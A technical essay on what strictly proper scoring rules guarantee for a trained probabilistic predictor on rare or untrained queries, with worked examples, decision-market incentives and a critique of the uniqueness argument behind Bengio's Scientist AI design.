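# What a strictly proper training objective determines, and leaves undetermined, on queries outside the training distribution

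## Background: queries, posteriors and scoring rules

A probabilistic predictor takes a question and returns a number between 0 and 1. Weather services have issued such numbers for decades, and researchers now train neural networks to produce them for questions about X-ray measurements, missing pixels or the truth of an English sentence. The standard way to grade the answers in training is a strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty that a forecaster can minimize in expectation only by reporting the correct probability. This property applies to each question separately. Users go on to ask questions that the network was not graded on in training, and it is not obvious what good training scores imply about those answers.

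The problem matters because some arguments for safe AI rest on the training target being unique. The clearest case is Scientist AI, a design from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the research organisation LawZero for a network that estimates how probable a statement is and is meant to have no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires a training objective minimized only by the predictor that gives the Bayesian answer to every question. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the objective as "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor". The hoped-for benefit, according to an earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is that only one answer is possible at the optimum, which leaves no room for an answer intended to influence the world. The same passage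 acknowledges that a real network will stop short of the optimum.

### Queries and their Bayesian answers

A query is a question to the predictor of the form "How probable is y, given context x?" For example, y could be that rain fell last night, and x that the grass is wet this morning. The query family is the set of all queries the predictor can take, and it can be large even when there are few variables. *Query Training* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and colleagues, 2020) considers queries about one variable given any subset of the others. With N variables, there are N × 2^(N−1) ways to pick the target and the evidence, so 20 variables give about 10.5 million, not counting the different values the evidence might take. Scientist AI allows a much broader family, in which x and y are statements in natural language, mathematics or code, up to a maximum length.

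Bayesian probability supplies the answers. Suppose that rain falls on one night in eight. After a rainy night the grass is wet nine times in ten; after a dry night it is wet three times in ten, thanks to dew and sprinklers. Out of 80 nights, then, 10 are rainy and lead to 9 wet mornings, while 70 are dry and lead to 21. That makes 30 wet mornings, of which 9 followed rain, and the answer to the query is 9/30, or 0.3. The probability before anyone looks at the grass (1/8) is the prior. The probability afterwards (0.3) is the posterior. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols:

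P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

The rates in the example were given, but a full Bayesian predictor has to infer them. It starts from a prior over whole theories of how the world works. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, that prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down, so a theory that takes ten more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. The longer theory becomes as probable as the shorter one only if it gives the observed data 1,024 times as much probability. To get the posterior over theories, the predictor multiplies each theory's prior by the probability that theory gives to the data, then rescales the results to sum to one. It answers a query by averaging all the theories' answers, weighted by that posterior.

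Bengio and colleagues write this answer as P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n), where P_0 is the prior and D_n is a dataset of n observations. The formula requires x and D_n together to have positive prior probability, because it divides by that probability. It conditions on the context x and the data D_n in the same way, but in practice the data stay fixed while the context changes with each query.

P_n is the target posterior, which the predictor is trained to approximate. If the data are thin or the prior is bad, P_n may give a true statement a low probability, and a perfectly trained network would reproduce that error. From here on, a prediction is "correct" if it matches P_n, even if P_n is wrong about the world.

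### Why a network stands in for the exact calculation

The lawn example needed only one division because it had already combined dew, sprinklers and everything else into a single rate. Real queries leave nearly everything unstated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the same two events to explain that going from rain to wet grass is easy, but going from wet grass back to rain requires summing over every other way the grass could have got wet. Each unstated yes/no variable doubles the number of terms in the sum, so thirty variables produce about a billion terms.

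One way round this is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move step by step through the possible explanations and collect a sample of them. The computation has to be repeated for each new problem, and even a single posterior may take a long time to compute, as Radev (2023) notes in *BayesFlow*, a paper on software for this kind of work.

Amortized inference moves the cost to the front. An amortized network is one network trained over many queries to return approximate posterior answers in a single pass, which for BayesFlow typically takes well under a second. Bånkestad, Barman and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized conditional inference under changing parameter information in small-angle X-ray scattering*, built one to study cellulose fibrils in paper. Different fibril arrangements can scatter X-rays in almost the same way, so a measured curve leaves several structures in play,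 and an analyst will want to ask what follows if, say, the fibril radius is already known. Their network takes the curve together with a description of which parameters the analyst has supplied. It then generates samples of the remaining ones, so a new question about the same curve needs no retraining. (Generating a sample takes repeated evaluations of the network here, so the "single pass" is a slight idealization.)

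A network can learn posteriors that nobody can compute, because running a simulator forwards produces samples from them. The simulator draws parameters from the prior and generates a measurement from them. The trainer hides some of the parameters and gives the network everything else. The hidden values are then a random draw from exactly the posterior that the network should report. In the lawn example, this means simulating many nights, keeping those followed by a wet morning, and noting whether it rained. It will have rained on about 30 per cent of them, and no one has to apply Bayes' rule to find this out. The trainer then needs only a way to grade a reported probability against a single outcome.

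### Grading one forecast

A scoring rule takes the reported distribution and the outcome and returns a penalty. Some authors flip the sign and speak of rewards. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with being the first to look, in 1950, for a rule that a forecaster could not exploit by reporting dishonestly. For a yes/no event, the Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss, which goes back to Good in 1952, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who reports 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.105 if the event occurs and 2.303 if it does not.

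Now take the wet lawn, where the correct probability of rain is 0.3, and let the forecaster report any q. The expected penalties are:

Log loss: L(q) = −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

Brier score: B(q) = 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = (q − 0.3)² + 0.21

The Brier curve has a single lowest point at q = 0.3, because the square in the second form of its line is smallest when it is zero. For log loss, the slope of L is (q − 0.3) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below 0.3 and positive above it, so that curve also has a single lowest point at 0.3. The last column below adds the distance |q − y|, a rule that looks just as reasonable.

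| Reported probability | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 |
| 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 1.643 | 0.570 | 0.660 |

Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If the chance of rain last night was 0.3 and a forecaster reports a probability q, the expected error is 0.3 + 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 0, so a forecaster who knows the chance was 0.3 does best by reporting that rain was impossible.

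A scoring rule is proper if reporting the correct distribution always achieves the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other report achieves it. For example, a rule that gives a penalty of 1 when the forecast falls on the wrong side of one half, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. In the lawn example, every report below 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the correct report of 0.3 ties with 0.1, 0.2 and 0. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, McCarthy first stated propriety clearly in its modern form in 1956.

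Even the honest forecaster pays 0.611 in log loss, since nobody can say for certain whether it rained. What a forecaster pays on top of that unavoidable amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the correct distribution p to the reported one q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. For a correct probability of 0.3 and a report of 0.5, it is 0.3 ln 0.6 + 0.7 ln 1.4 = 0.082, which is the gap between 0.693 and 0.611 in the table. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, which is equivalent to log loss being strictly proper. The order of the arguments matters, since the divergence from 0.3 to 0.9 is 1.033 and the divergence from 0.9 to 0.3 is 0.794.

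The Brier score and log loss have the same optimal report but can rank other reports differently. If the true probability is 0.3, reports of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same expected Brier score, but 0.5 has the lower expected log loss. A network that falls short of the optimum will therefore trade off its errors differently depending on which rule it was trained with.

### From one forecast to an average over queries

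An amortized network has to answer many queries, so someone must choose which ones to use in training and how often. The training query distribution, π, gives the probability that each query is selected for scoring during training. For example, a flashcard app for language learners might show "bread" on one card in ten, "thunder" on one in a thousand, and "notary" never, because that word isn't in the deck.

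For discrete queries like these, the support of π is the set of queries with positive probability, which includes "bread" and "thunder" but not "notary". For continuous queries such as temperatures, each exact value has probability zero, so the support is instead defined as the smallest closed set that has probability one under π. If training draws temperatures uniformly between −10 and 40 degrees, the support is that interval, including its endpoints.

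The deployment query distribution, λ, gives the probability of each query arising in use. For the language learner, these queries are the words needed after a move to Lisbon, where someone buying a flat may need the word "notary" every week. Bengio and colleagues define λ through the process that selects queries at run time, after training. The definitions do not require λ to equal π.

With π in hand, the grade for a whole network Q is an average. Take each query, work out the expected log loss of the network's answer, weight it by π and add up. Subtracting the lowest achievable value leaves the excess loss:

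ε = Σ π(x, y) · KL(P_n(y | x) ‖ Q(y | x))

Each KL term compares the target's yes/no forecast with the network's. For continuous queries, an integral replaces the sum. The scoring rule determines the KL terms but not their weights, which the trainer can change without changing the rule.

*Query Training* illustrates both choices. Each training step draws an example from the data and, separately, a random mask that hides some of the example's variables. The network is trained with log loss (cross-entropy) on the hidden variables. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues recommend matching the mask distribution to the queries expected in use, with a uniform distribution as the default. An earlier paper, *Learning undirected models via query training* (2019), warns of "query overfitting" when training and test queries come from different distributions.

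Drawing masks uniformly is a choice about which queries to train on. With 20 variables, a uniform draw over all masks reveals at most two variables only about once in 5,000 draws. A user who typically knows the values of one or two variables and wants to infer the rest would be making queries that almost never appeared in training.

The excess loss from a wrong answer depends on the query's weight, which is its share of the training queries. Suppose there are two queries, and the network answers the lawn query perfectly but answers 0.9 on the second, where the target posterior is 0.6. The KL divergence on the second query is 0.311. The excess loss is 0.156 if the two queries are equally frequent in training, 0.031 if the second makes up a tenth of training, and 0.0003 if it makes up a thousandth. If the second query has zero weight, the excess loss is zero, even though the answer is just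 as wrong and the same strictly proper rule is used.

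## What the minimum of the objective fixes and what it leaves open

A query with zero weight in the objective can receive any answer without changing the objective's value. The general rule has a short proof, which also shows which answers training determines.

### The uniqueness theorem

Number the queries. For query i, let π_i be its share of training, p_i the target posterior and q_i the network's answer. The expected log loss of the whole network is

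L(Q) = Σ π_i [−p_i ln q_i − (1 − p_i) ln(1 − q_i)]

Adding and subtracting p_i ln p_i and (1 − p_i) ln(1 − p_i) inside the brackets splits the loss into two sums:

L(Q) = Σ π_i H(p_i) + Σ π_i KL(p_i ‖ q_i)

Here H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the target, the average penalty on a perfect answer. The entropy sum contains no q_i, so training can lower the loss only through the KL sum.

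That KL divergence is never negative follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Applying it to both terms gives

−KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ (q − p) + (p − q) = 0

with equality only when q = p. (If p is 0 or 1, one term drops out and the other leads to the same conclusion.)

A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so q_i must equal p_i wherever π_i is positive. Where π_i is zero, the term is zero for any q_i. A predictor therefore minimizes the expected log loss exactly when it matches the target on π-almost every query, meaning on a set of queries that has probability one under π.

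Waghmare and Ziegel prove a version for scoring rules in general and for a much wider range of outcomes than yes and no. A rule is strictly proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of context and outcome, only forecasts that match the true conditional distribution at almost every context minimize the expected score. "Almost every" is measured under the distribution that generates the contexts, which in training is π. They credit earlier appearances of the result to Tsyplakov in 2011 and to Holzmann and Eulert in 2014.

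To apply the theorem to the lawn example, suppose that training includes only two queries. The first, whether the grass is wet after a rainy night, has probability 0.7 and target 0.9. The second, whether the sprinkler ran on a dry night, has probability 0.3 and target 0.2. Training never includes the query of whether rain fell given wet grass, which has target 0.3.

| Query | π | Target | Entropy | Share of the minimum loss |
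|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet grass, given rain | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.228 |
| Sprinkler ran, given a dry night | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| Rain, given wet grass | 0 | 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 |

The minimum is about 0.378 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). A network reaches it by outputting 0.9 and 0.2 on the first two queries, whatever it outputs on the third. The loss is the same whether the third output is 0.3 or 0.001. With an output of 0.001, though, the KL divergence on the third query is 1.46 nats, almost four times the minimum loss.

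Replacing log loss with another strictly proper scoring rule does not change which networks reach the minimum, provided the network is flexible enough to output both targets. Under the Brier score, the minimum is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.111, and the networks that reach it still output 0.9 and 0.2 on the two training queries and any value outside the training distribution. The same proof applies because the expected loss under any strictly proper rule splits into an entropy and a divergence that is zero only at the target, as it does for log loss.

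More samples don't help with the third query either. A thousand training draws include about 700 outcomes for the first query and 300 for the second, so the observed frequencies will typically be off by about 0.011 and 0.023. After a million draws, the typical errors shrink to about 0.0004 and 0.0007. The third query has no outcomes in either case. Enlarging the dataset D_n, on which the target itself depends, may move the third target from 0.3 to a better-informed number, but unless π changes too, the objective still doesn't penalize the network for missing it.

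More computing power brings the optimizer closer to the minimum but does not determine the third answer, because the minimum here is a line of networks, one for each possible third answer. In practice the queries share weights, so training on the first two will also change the third answer, but the objective does not depend on what that answer is.

For a discrete query family, then, average log loss has a unique minimizer exactly when π gives every query positive probability. In principle, log loss could therefore serve as the objective that Bengio and colleagues require. Their query family is countable and its queries have bounded length, so a trainer could give every query a positive probability of being sampled. For queries of 20 tokens, the trainer could draw each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. Any particular query would then come up with probability of about 10^(−94), so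 the minimizer would be unique, but this would be of little practical use, for reasons that belong in the discussion of rare queries.

A minimum under π also does not by itself guarantee convergence under λ, the distribution of deployment queries. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that, as training goes on, the share of deployment queries on which the predictor misses P_n by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero. In the lawn example, this assumption could fail for a user who only asks about rain given wet grass, even if the network is at the exact minimum of its training loss.

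### Continuous queries

When queries contain a continuous quantity, the objective can leave the answer undetermined even for a query inside the training range. Suppose a network is given a temperature and must report the probability that a certain seed germinates. The training temperatures are drawn uniformly between −10 and 40 degrees, so any single value, such as 20, has probability zero. A network that matches the target everywhere except at exactly 20 degrees, where it answers 0.001, therefore has the same expected loss as a perfect one.

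The exceptions can be much more numerous than that. There are only countably many rational numbers, so they too have total probability zero under a uniform distribution. A predictor could be wrong at every temperature that anyone can write down as a finite decimal and still minimize the expected loss. (A digital computer stores only finitely many temperatures, so strictly speaking its queries are discrete and the exact values have tiny positive probabilities.)

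Continuity rules this out. If the target p(x) and the predictor q(x) are both continuous in x and agree π-almost everywhere, they agree at every point of the support. Suppose instead that they differ by δ > 0 at a point x₀ in the support. By continuity, they differ by more than δ/2 throughout some open neighborhood of x₀. That neighborhood has positive probability under π, because otherwise removing it from the support would leave a smaller closed set that still carried all the probability. The two functions therefore disagree on a set of positive probability, which contradicts the assumption.

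In the seed example, this determines the answer at every temperature from −10 to 40 degrees, including 20 and both endpoints. The result requires both the predictor and the target to be continuous. Standard neural networks with finite weights are continuous in their numerical inputs, but the target may not be. If a seed's chance of germinating jumps at some threshold temperature, no continuous network can match it exactly, and a discontinuous predictor could give any answer at the threshold itself.

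Outside the closed support, continuity alone does not determine the predictor's answer at any point. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the support, so that d is 0 between −10 and 40 degrees and 1 at 41. For any number c, a predictor whose odds are the target odds multiplied by e^(c·d(x)) is continuous, equals the target on the entire support, and minimizes the expected loss. If the target at 41 degrees is 0.3, then c = 7 gives an answer of 0.998 and c = −7 gives 0.0004. Narrowing this range requires a limit on how fast the predictor may change, or some other restriction on its form.

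### Queries without a target

In all of these examples, the query left out of training had a target. The posterior probability of rain given wet grass was 0.3 whether or not training included that query, and a trainer could have added it. But a query has no target when its context has prior probability zero, because the ratio that defines the posterior is then 0/0. Including the query in training more often does not define one.

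Bengio and colleagues therefore call the posterior uniquely defined only when P_0(x = 1, D_n) > 0, the condition attached to their formula. Contradictions fail this condition, and the query language contains many of them because it allows any combination of statements with "and" and "not". Contexts that deny the data also fail it. Suppose D_n records, as a direct measurement, that a thermometer read 21 degrees at noon. The context "the thermometer did not read 21 degrees at noon" is consistent on its own, but its joint probability with D_n is zero. Someone might reasonably want to know what would have followed from a different reading, but P_n has no defined value for that query.

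The same paper treats P_n as defined on every query in the family and requires the minimizer to be unique on every query. These two conditions are consistent only if the family excludes contexts of probability zero. A designer could impose that exclusion, but applying it may be hard because, as the paper also notes, determining whether a statement has probability 0 or 1 can take a lot of computation.

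Another gap concerns questions about interventions. The predictor should be able to estimate what would happen if the system released a particular forecast, which is different from estimating what would happen given the observation that it had released one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal model does not yet include these interventional queries and leave that to future work.

Contexts of probability zero are unavoidable with continuous quantities, since any exact temperature, for example, has probability zero. The continuity argument handles these contexts only relative to a choice of variable, as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox shows. Suppose a point is picked uniformly at random on a globe. Given that it lies on the great circle made up of the 0° and 180° meridians, what is the probability that it lies within 30 degrees of the equator?

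The circle has probability zero, so a natural approach is to condition on a thin region around it and let the region shrink. If the region is a pair of thin wedges between neighboring meridians, the answer is 1/2, because the wedges are widest at the equator and narrow to nothing at the poles, which puts half of their area within 30 degrees of the equator. For a thin band of constant width, the answer is 1/3, because only arc length matters and 120 of the circle's 360 degrees lie within 30 degrees of the equator. The answers differ even though both regions shrink to the same circle. Kolmogorov discussed the puzzle in his 1933 book on the foundations of probability and concluded that conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero is inadmissible.

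The same disagreement would arise between networks. Suppose one network's context is the longitude of a simulated point, and another's is the point's distance from the plane of the great circle. If both networks are continuous and reach the minimum of their objectives, the first outputs 1/2 at longitudes 0 and 180, and the second outputs 1/3 at distance zero. Each output is the only one a continuous minimizer can give, even though the two contexts correspond to the same points on the globe. Continuity therefore determines a unique answer only after someone chooses which variable to use as the context.

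Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, in work from the 1950s, took a different approach to conditions of probability zero. They made conditional probability the basic notion instead of defining it as a ratio. In Rényi's system, P(a | b) exists for every b in a chosen class of conditions; Popper's covers every pair of statements. Popper had a philosophical motive, since he held that universal laws of nature have probability zero, and scientists reason from such laws all the time. Both systems keep the multiplication rule

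P(a and b | c) = P(a | b and c) · P(b | c)

When P(b | c) is zero, both sides of the product rule are zero, so any value of P(a | b and c) satisfies this instance of it. Other instances can still constrain the answers, for example by relating the answers to several questions that share the same zero-probability context. But the axioms generally leave a choice, and whoever specifies the prior has to make it. In the globe example, they would have to stipulate 1/2 or 1/3.

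This also affects how one would train the network. A simulator can supply examples for a neglected query such as the one about rain, because it generates thousands of wet mornings. It will never generate a contradiction or an event outside its own prior. Even with a Popper-style target, a trainer would have to write down the answers for those cases, or compute them by other means, before a scoring rule could be applied.

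### Forecasts about actions nobody takes

The unasked query also arises in decision markets, an idea of Robin Hanson's in which forecasters predict the consequences of each available action and a decision maker then uses the forecasts to pick one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) gives the example of a company that collects a sales forecast for each of several marketing campaigns and then runs only one. Nobody finds out what sales the other campaigns would have produced, so nobody can score those forecasts.

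The problem arises when a decision limits what people can observe afterwards, which not every decision does. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who hears a rain forecast and then books either the town park or a banquet hall. She sees whether it rains whichever she books, so she can score the forecast in both cases.

For forecasts that do depend on the action, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, separate two senses of being correct. Let A be the action, Y the outcome and F a forecast that gives a distribution of Y for each possible action. Let P_M(A = a | do(F)) be the probability, in a causal model M of the situation, that someone takes action a once the forecaster has issued F. The "do" marks that issuing the forecast may itself change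 what happens. The definitions are then:

- F is observationally correct if F(Y | A = a) = P_M(Y | A = a, do(F)) for every a with P_M(A = a | do(F)) > 0.
- F is counterfactually correct if the same equation holds for every a with P_M(A = a | do(F)) = 0.

A forecast is correct if it is both observationally and counterfactually correct. A scoring rule is observationally strictly proper for a class of models if, in every model in the class, only observationally correct forecasts achieve the best expected score. It is counterfactually strictly proper if only counterfactually correct forecasts do, and strictly proper if it is both.

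If the forecast does not influence the action or the outcome, any ordinary strictly proper rule is observationally strictly proper. It is not counterfactually strictly proper, because two forecasts that differ only on actions of probability zero have the same expected score, as Boeken and colleagues note at the end of their proof. The lawn example shows the same thing, with queries in place of actions and π in place of the action probabilities.

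When the forecast does influence the action, the problem is worse, because a false forecast can score better than an honest one. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm's work on decision rules. Action 0 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 1 with probability 0.25, and the decision maker always takes the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.5 and 0.25, the decision maker takes action 0 and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 and 0.25, the decision maker takes action 1 and the expected penalty falls to 0.1875, since an event with probability 0.25 is easier to predict than a coin flip. The false report about action 0 is never tested, and the decision maker takes the worse action.

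A natural fix is to take every action occasionally. Suppose the decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other action 10 per cent. The false report is then caught in one case out of ten, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.34. The table compares the two reports under this rule and under several ways of adjusting the score.

| Decision rule | Score | Honest report (0.5, 0.25) | False report (0.2, 0.25) |
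|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast | Brier penalty | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Higher forecast 90% of the time | Brier penalty | 0.244 | 0.203 |
| Higher forecast 90% of the time | Brier penalty divided by the action's probability | 0.438 | 0.528 |
| Higher forecast 90% of the time | Brier penalty minus its unavoidable part | 0 | 0.009 |
| Always the higher forecast | Brier penalty minus its unavoidable part | 0 | 0 |

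As the second row shows, giving every action a positive probability is not enough. The liar still scores better, because the lie makes the easy-to-predict action more likely. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that an ordinary scoring rule is not even observationally proper across such situations if some wrong forecast for a predictable outcome scores better than the correct forecast for a less predictable one. The Brier score and log loss both have this feature.

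Dividing the score by the probability of the chosen action fixes the problem. Wang and Pfeiffer, building on work by Chen and others, require a decision rule that gives each action a probability φ_a > 0, and they multiply the score by 1/φ_a after action a. In expectation the two factors cancel:

Σ φ_a · (1/φ_a) · s_a = Σ s_a

where s_a is the expected score of the forecast for action a. Every action now counts equally, no matter how rarely the decision maker takes it, and a risk-neutral forecaster gains nothing by changing the probabilities. The forecaster does not even need to know them, as long as all of them are positive.

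Boeken and colleagues give three conditions under which the weighted score is strictly proper for all actions, including unlikely ones. Every action must have positive probability under every model in the class and after every possible forecast. The distribution of outcomes given the action must not depend on the forecast, a condition they call forecast-invariance. The underlying rule must be strictly proper in the ordinary sense. The scorer must also know the action probabilities or have an unbiased estimate of the weighted score, and the paper leaves open whether such estimates exist.

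These guarantees require multiplying the score for an action with probability 0.001 by 1,000, so a forecaster's actual payment can differ greatly from its expected value. The decision maker also has to be willing to take actions that look bad according to the forecasts. A company can do this with marketing campaigns at some cost, but a hospital could hardly do it with treatments that it expects to kill patients.

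The last two rows use another repair from the same paper, which removes the reward for easy questions by subtracting the entropy part of the penalty. This leaves the divergence between forecast and truth, averaged over the actions taken, which corresponds to excess loss in training. The decision maker doesn't know the entropy but can estimate the divergence from repeated outcomes; for the Brier score, the estimator needs at least two observations of each action. If every action has positive probability, only the honest report is now optimal. If the decision maker always follows the higher forecast, the liar ties with the honest forecaster, so forecasters no longer gain by lying but still have no incentive to tell the truth about the action not taken.

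An amortized network trained with a fixed π is the case in that last row. Its answers don't affect which queries it is trained on, so it cannot lower its loss by steering training toward easy ones. This would change if its answers determined which queries were scored. Bengio and colleagues rule out one route to that by forbidding any training signal based on the consequences of deploying the predictor's answers. They do allow later observations into the dataset for a future training run. But their guardrail blocks outputs whose predicted harm is too high, so those observations would not include the results of releasing a blocked output. A mistaken forecast of harm could therefore keep out the direct evidence that would correct it, leaving the next predictor to rely on its prior and on data about other cases.

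## Queries that training asks rarely

At the exact minimum of the objective, the network correctly answers every query that has positive weight in training. Real training runs end with some excess loss ε above that minimum. How tightly this limits the network's error on a particular query depends on the size of ε relative to the query's weight.

### What a small excess loss guarantees

The excess loss is a sum of terms π(q) · KL(q), where KL(q) now stands for the divergence from the target posterior to the network's answer on query q. No term is negative, so no single term can be larger than the sum:

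KL(q) ≤ ε / π(q)

Pinsker's inequality converts this into a distance between probabilities. If the target is p and the network answers a, then

KL(p ‖ a) ≥ 2(p − a)²

For yes/no questions the proof is short. Subtract the right side from the left and let a vary. The slope of the difference is (a − p) · [1/(a(1 − a)) − 4], and the bracket is never negative because a(1 − a) is at most 1/4. The difference therefore falls until a reaches p, where it is zero, and rises afterwards, so it is never negative. Combining the two inequalities gives

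|p − a| ≤ √(ε / (2π(q)))

The left side is the total variation distance between the two forecasts, which for a yes/no question is the gap between the two probabilities. The table gives both bounds for ε = 0.0001. Its last column shows the result of applying the KL bound directly to the lawn query, where the target is 0.3.

| Query's share of training | KL at most | Error at most (Pinsker) | Answers still possible for a target of 0.3 |
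|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.005 to 0.89 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | no limit | practically anything |

The KL bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a network's entire excess loss might come from this one query.

Only a few queries can have a useful guarantee of this kind. When ε is 0.0001, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on a query requires that query to have a share of at least 0.005. The shares add up to one, so at most 200 queries can have a share that large. At a share of 0.00005 or less, Pinsker's bound does not limit the error, so fewer than 20,000 queries can have any guarantee from it.

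The guarantee for the average query is much better. If the network's error on a query is above δ, the KL divergence there is above 2δ². Such queries can therefore make up at most a share ε/(2δ²) of π, since otherwise they alone would contribute more than the whole excess loss. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.5 per cent.

This percentage is a share of draws from π, and it can cover a large number of distinct queries. Suppose ten common queries make up 99.6 per cent of training and a million rare ones make up the rest. The model's answers to all million rare queries could be wrong by slightly more than 0.1 without exceeding the limit.

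Similarly, a language model can have a low KL divergence from the data and still give some responses far too little probability. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the model. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also measures how often this ratio is N or more, and proves that the proportion is at most KL/ln(N/e). For a KL divergence of 1 and N = 1,000, the bound is 17 per cent, and a worst-case pair of distributions shows that the bound is tight. In the paper's experiments on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence improved steadily during training, but this proportion sometimes rose.

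### The cost of one wrong answer

Suppose the lawn query makes up one billionth of training, and the network outputs 0.001 where the target is 0.3. The KL divergence is again 1.46 nats, so the mistake adds about 1.5 billionths of a nat to the loss. A network with an excess loss of 0.0001 nats could make about 68,000 such mistakes, on queries that together make up 0.007 per cent of training.

Understating a small probability adds even less to the loss. If the target is 0.01 and the network answers 0.0001, the divergence is only 0.036 nats, and the same excess loss could include about 2.8 million such errors. Pinsker's inequality doesn't help here because it bounds the absolute difference, which is already less than 0.01. But an error by a factor of 100 could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure against the event.

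An ordinary test might not reveal the 68,000 mistakes either. A million fresh draws from π would include about 68 of them. They would raise the average loss by about 0.0001, but the sampling error of that average is around 0.0004 if typical queries are as uncertain as the one about the lawn. Someone who checked individual outcomes would be more likely to notice the mistakes, because it would have rained in about 20 of the 68 cases, each time after a forecast of 0.001.

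So one cannot tell from the size of the loss which answers are wrong. Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands by training loss, then argue on grounds other than the loss that few predictors within a band are dangerous.

### Getting each query right and getting all of them right

For any fixed query with positive probability, the bound goes to zero as ε does. But a very well-trained network may still give bad answers to some queries.

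In this example, the queries are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, query k makes up a share 2^(−k) of training, and every target is 0.3. Predictor m answers every query correctly except query m, where it answers 0.001. Its excess loss is 1.46 × 2^(−m), which is 0.73 for the first predictor, 0.0014 for the tenth and 0.0000014 for the twentieth. As m grows, the loss tends to zero, and each query is eventually answered correctly by all later predictors, since only predictor k gets query k wrong. But every predictor still has one answer that is wrong by 0.299.

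Mathematicians call the first kind of success pointwise convergence. Uniform convergence would require the largest error over all queries to go to zero, and here that error stays the same. Which of the two matters depends on who picks the query and when. A user who puts the same question to each new version of the network will eventually get correct answers, but someone who searches one finished network for its worst answer will find a bad one every time.

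With finitely many queries, all of positive probability, uniform convergence does follow when the excess loss goes to zero, but the rarest query determines how small that loss must be. At least one of N queries has probability 1/N or less, so even when all are equally likely, guaranteeing an error of at most δ on every query requires an excess loss of at most 2δ²/N. With 20 variables, there are 10.5 million choices of target and evidence. If each choice counts as one query, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on every answer requires an excess loss below 2 billionths of a nat.

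Natural language has too many possible queries for this guarantee to be achievable in practice. If training sampled uniformly from the roughly 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, the excess loss would have to fall to about 2 × 10^(−96) to guarantee every answer to within 0.1.

Choosing a different π can't fix this. At most a billion strings can have a probability of one in a billion or more, because otherwise the total would exceed one, so all but about one string in 10^85 must have a lower probability. A trainer could use sensible questions for 99 per cent of training and random strings for the other 1 per cent. This would formally satisfy the uniqueness condition, but each random string would have a probability of only about 10^(−96).

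Most of those strings are gibberish, and the network's answers to them don't matter. But even if only one string in 10^50 were a sensible question, there would still be 10^44 sensible questions.

### Queries that the trainer never draws

So far the loss has been the exact expected loss under π. In practice a trainer has a finite number of draws, and a query with positive probability may not come up at all. The chance that n independent draws all miss query q is

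(1 − π(q))^n ≈ e^(−nπ(q))

If a flashcard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn each time, there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't appear in the first 1,000 draws, and a 0.7 per cent chance that it won't appear in the first 5,000. A query with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not appear in a million draws.

A few draws may not be much better than none if the network can use only those outcomes. After three draws of the lawn query, there is a 34 per cent chance that it never rained and a 3 per cent chance that it rained every time. In either case, a network that reported the observed frequency would answer 0 or 1, so its expected log loss on that query would be infinite. Chen and colleagues use the same example, with a biased coin, to show that the expected KL divergence of a maximum-likelihood model can be infinite. To answer rare queries well, a network has to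 use what it learned from other queries.

After n draws from the training distribution, the missing mass is the total probability of all queries that have not yet come up. The trainer may not be able to compute it, but can estimate it with the Good-Turing method, which divides the number of queries that came up exactly once by n. If 1,200 queries came up exactly once in 10,000 draws, the estimate is 12 per cent.

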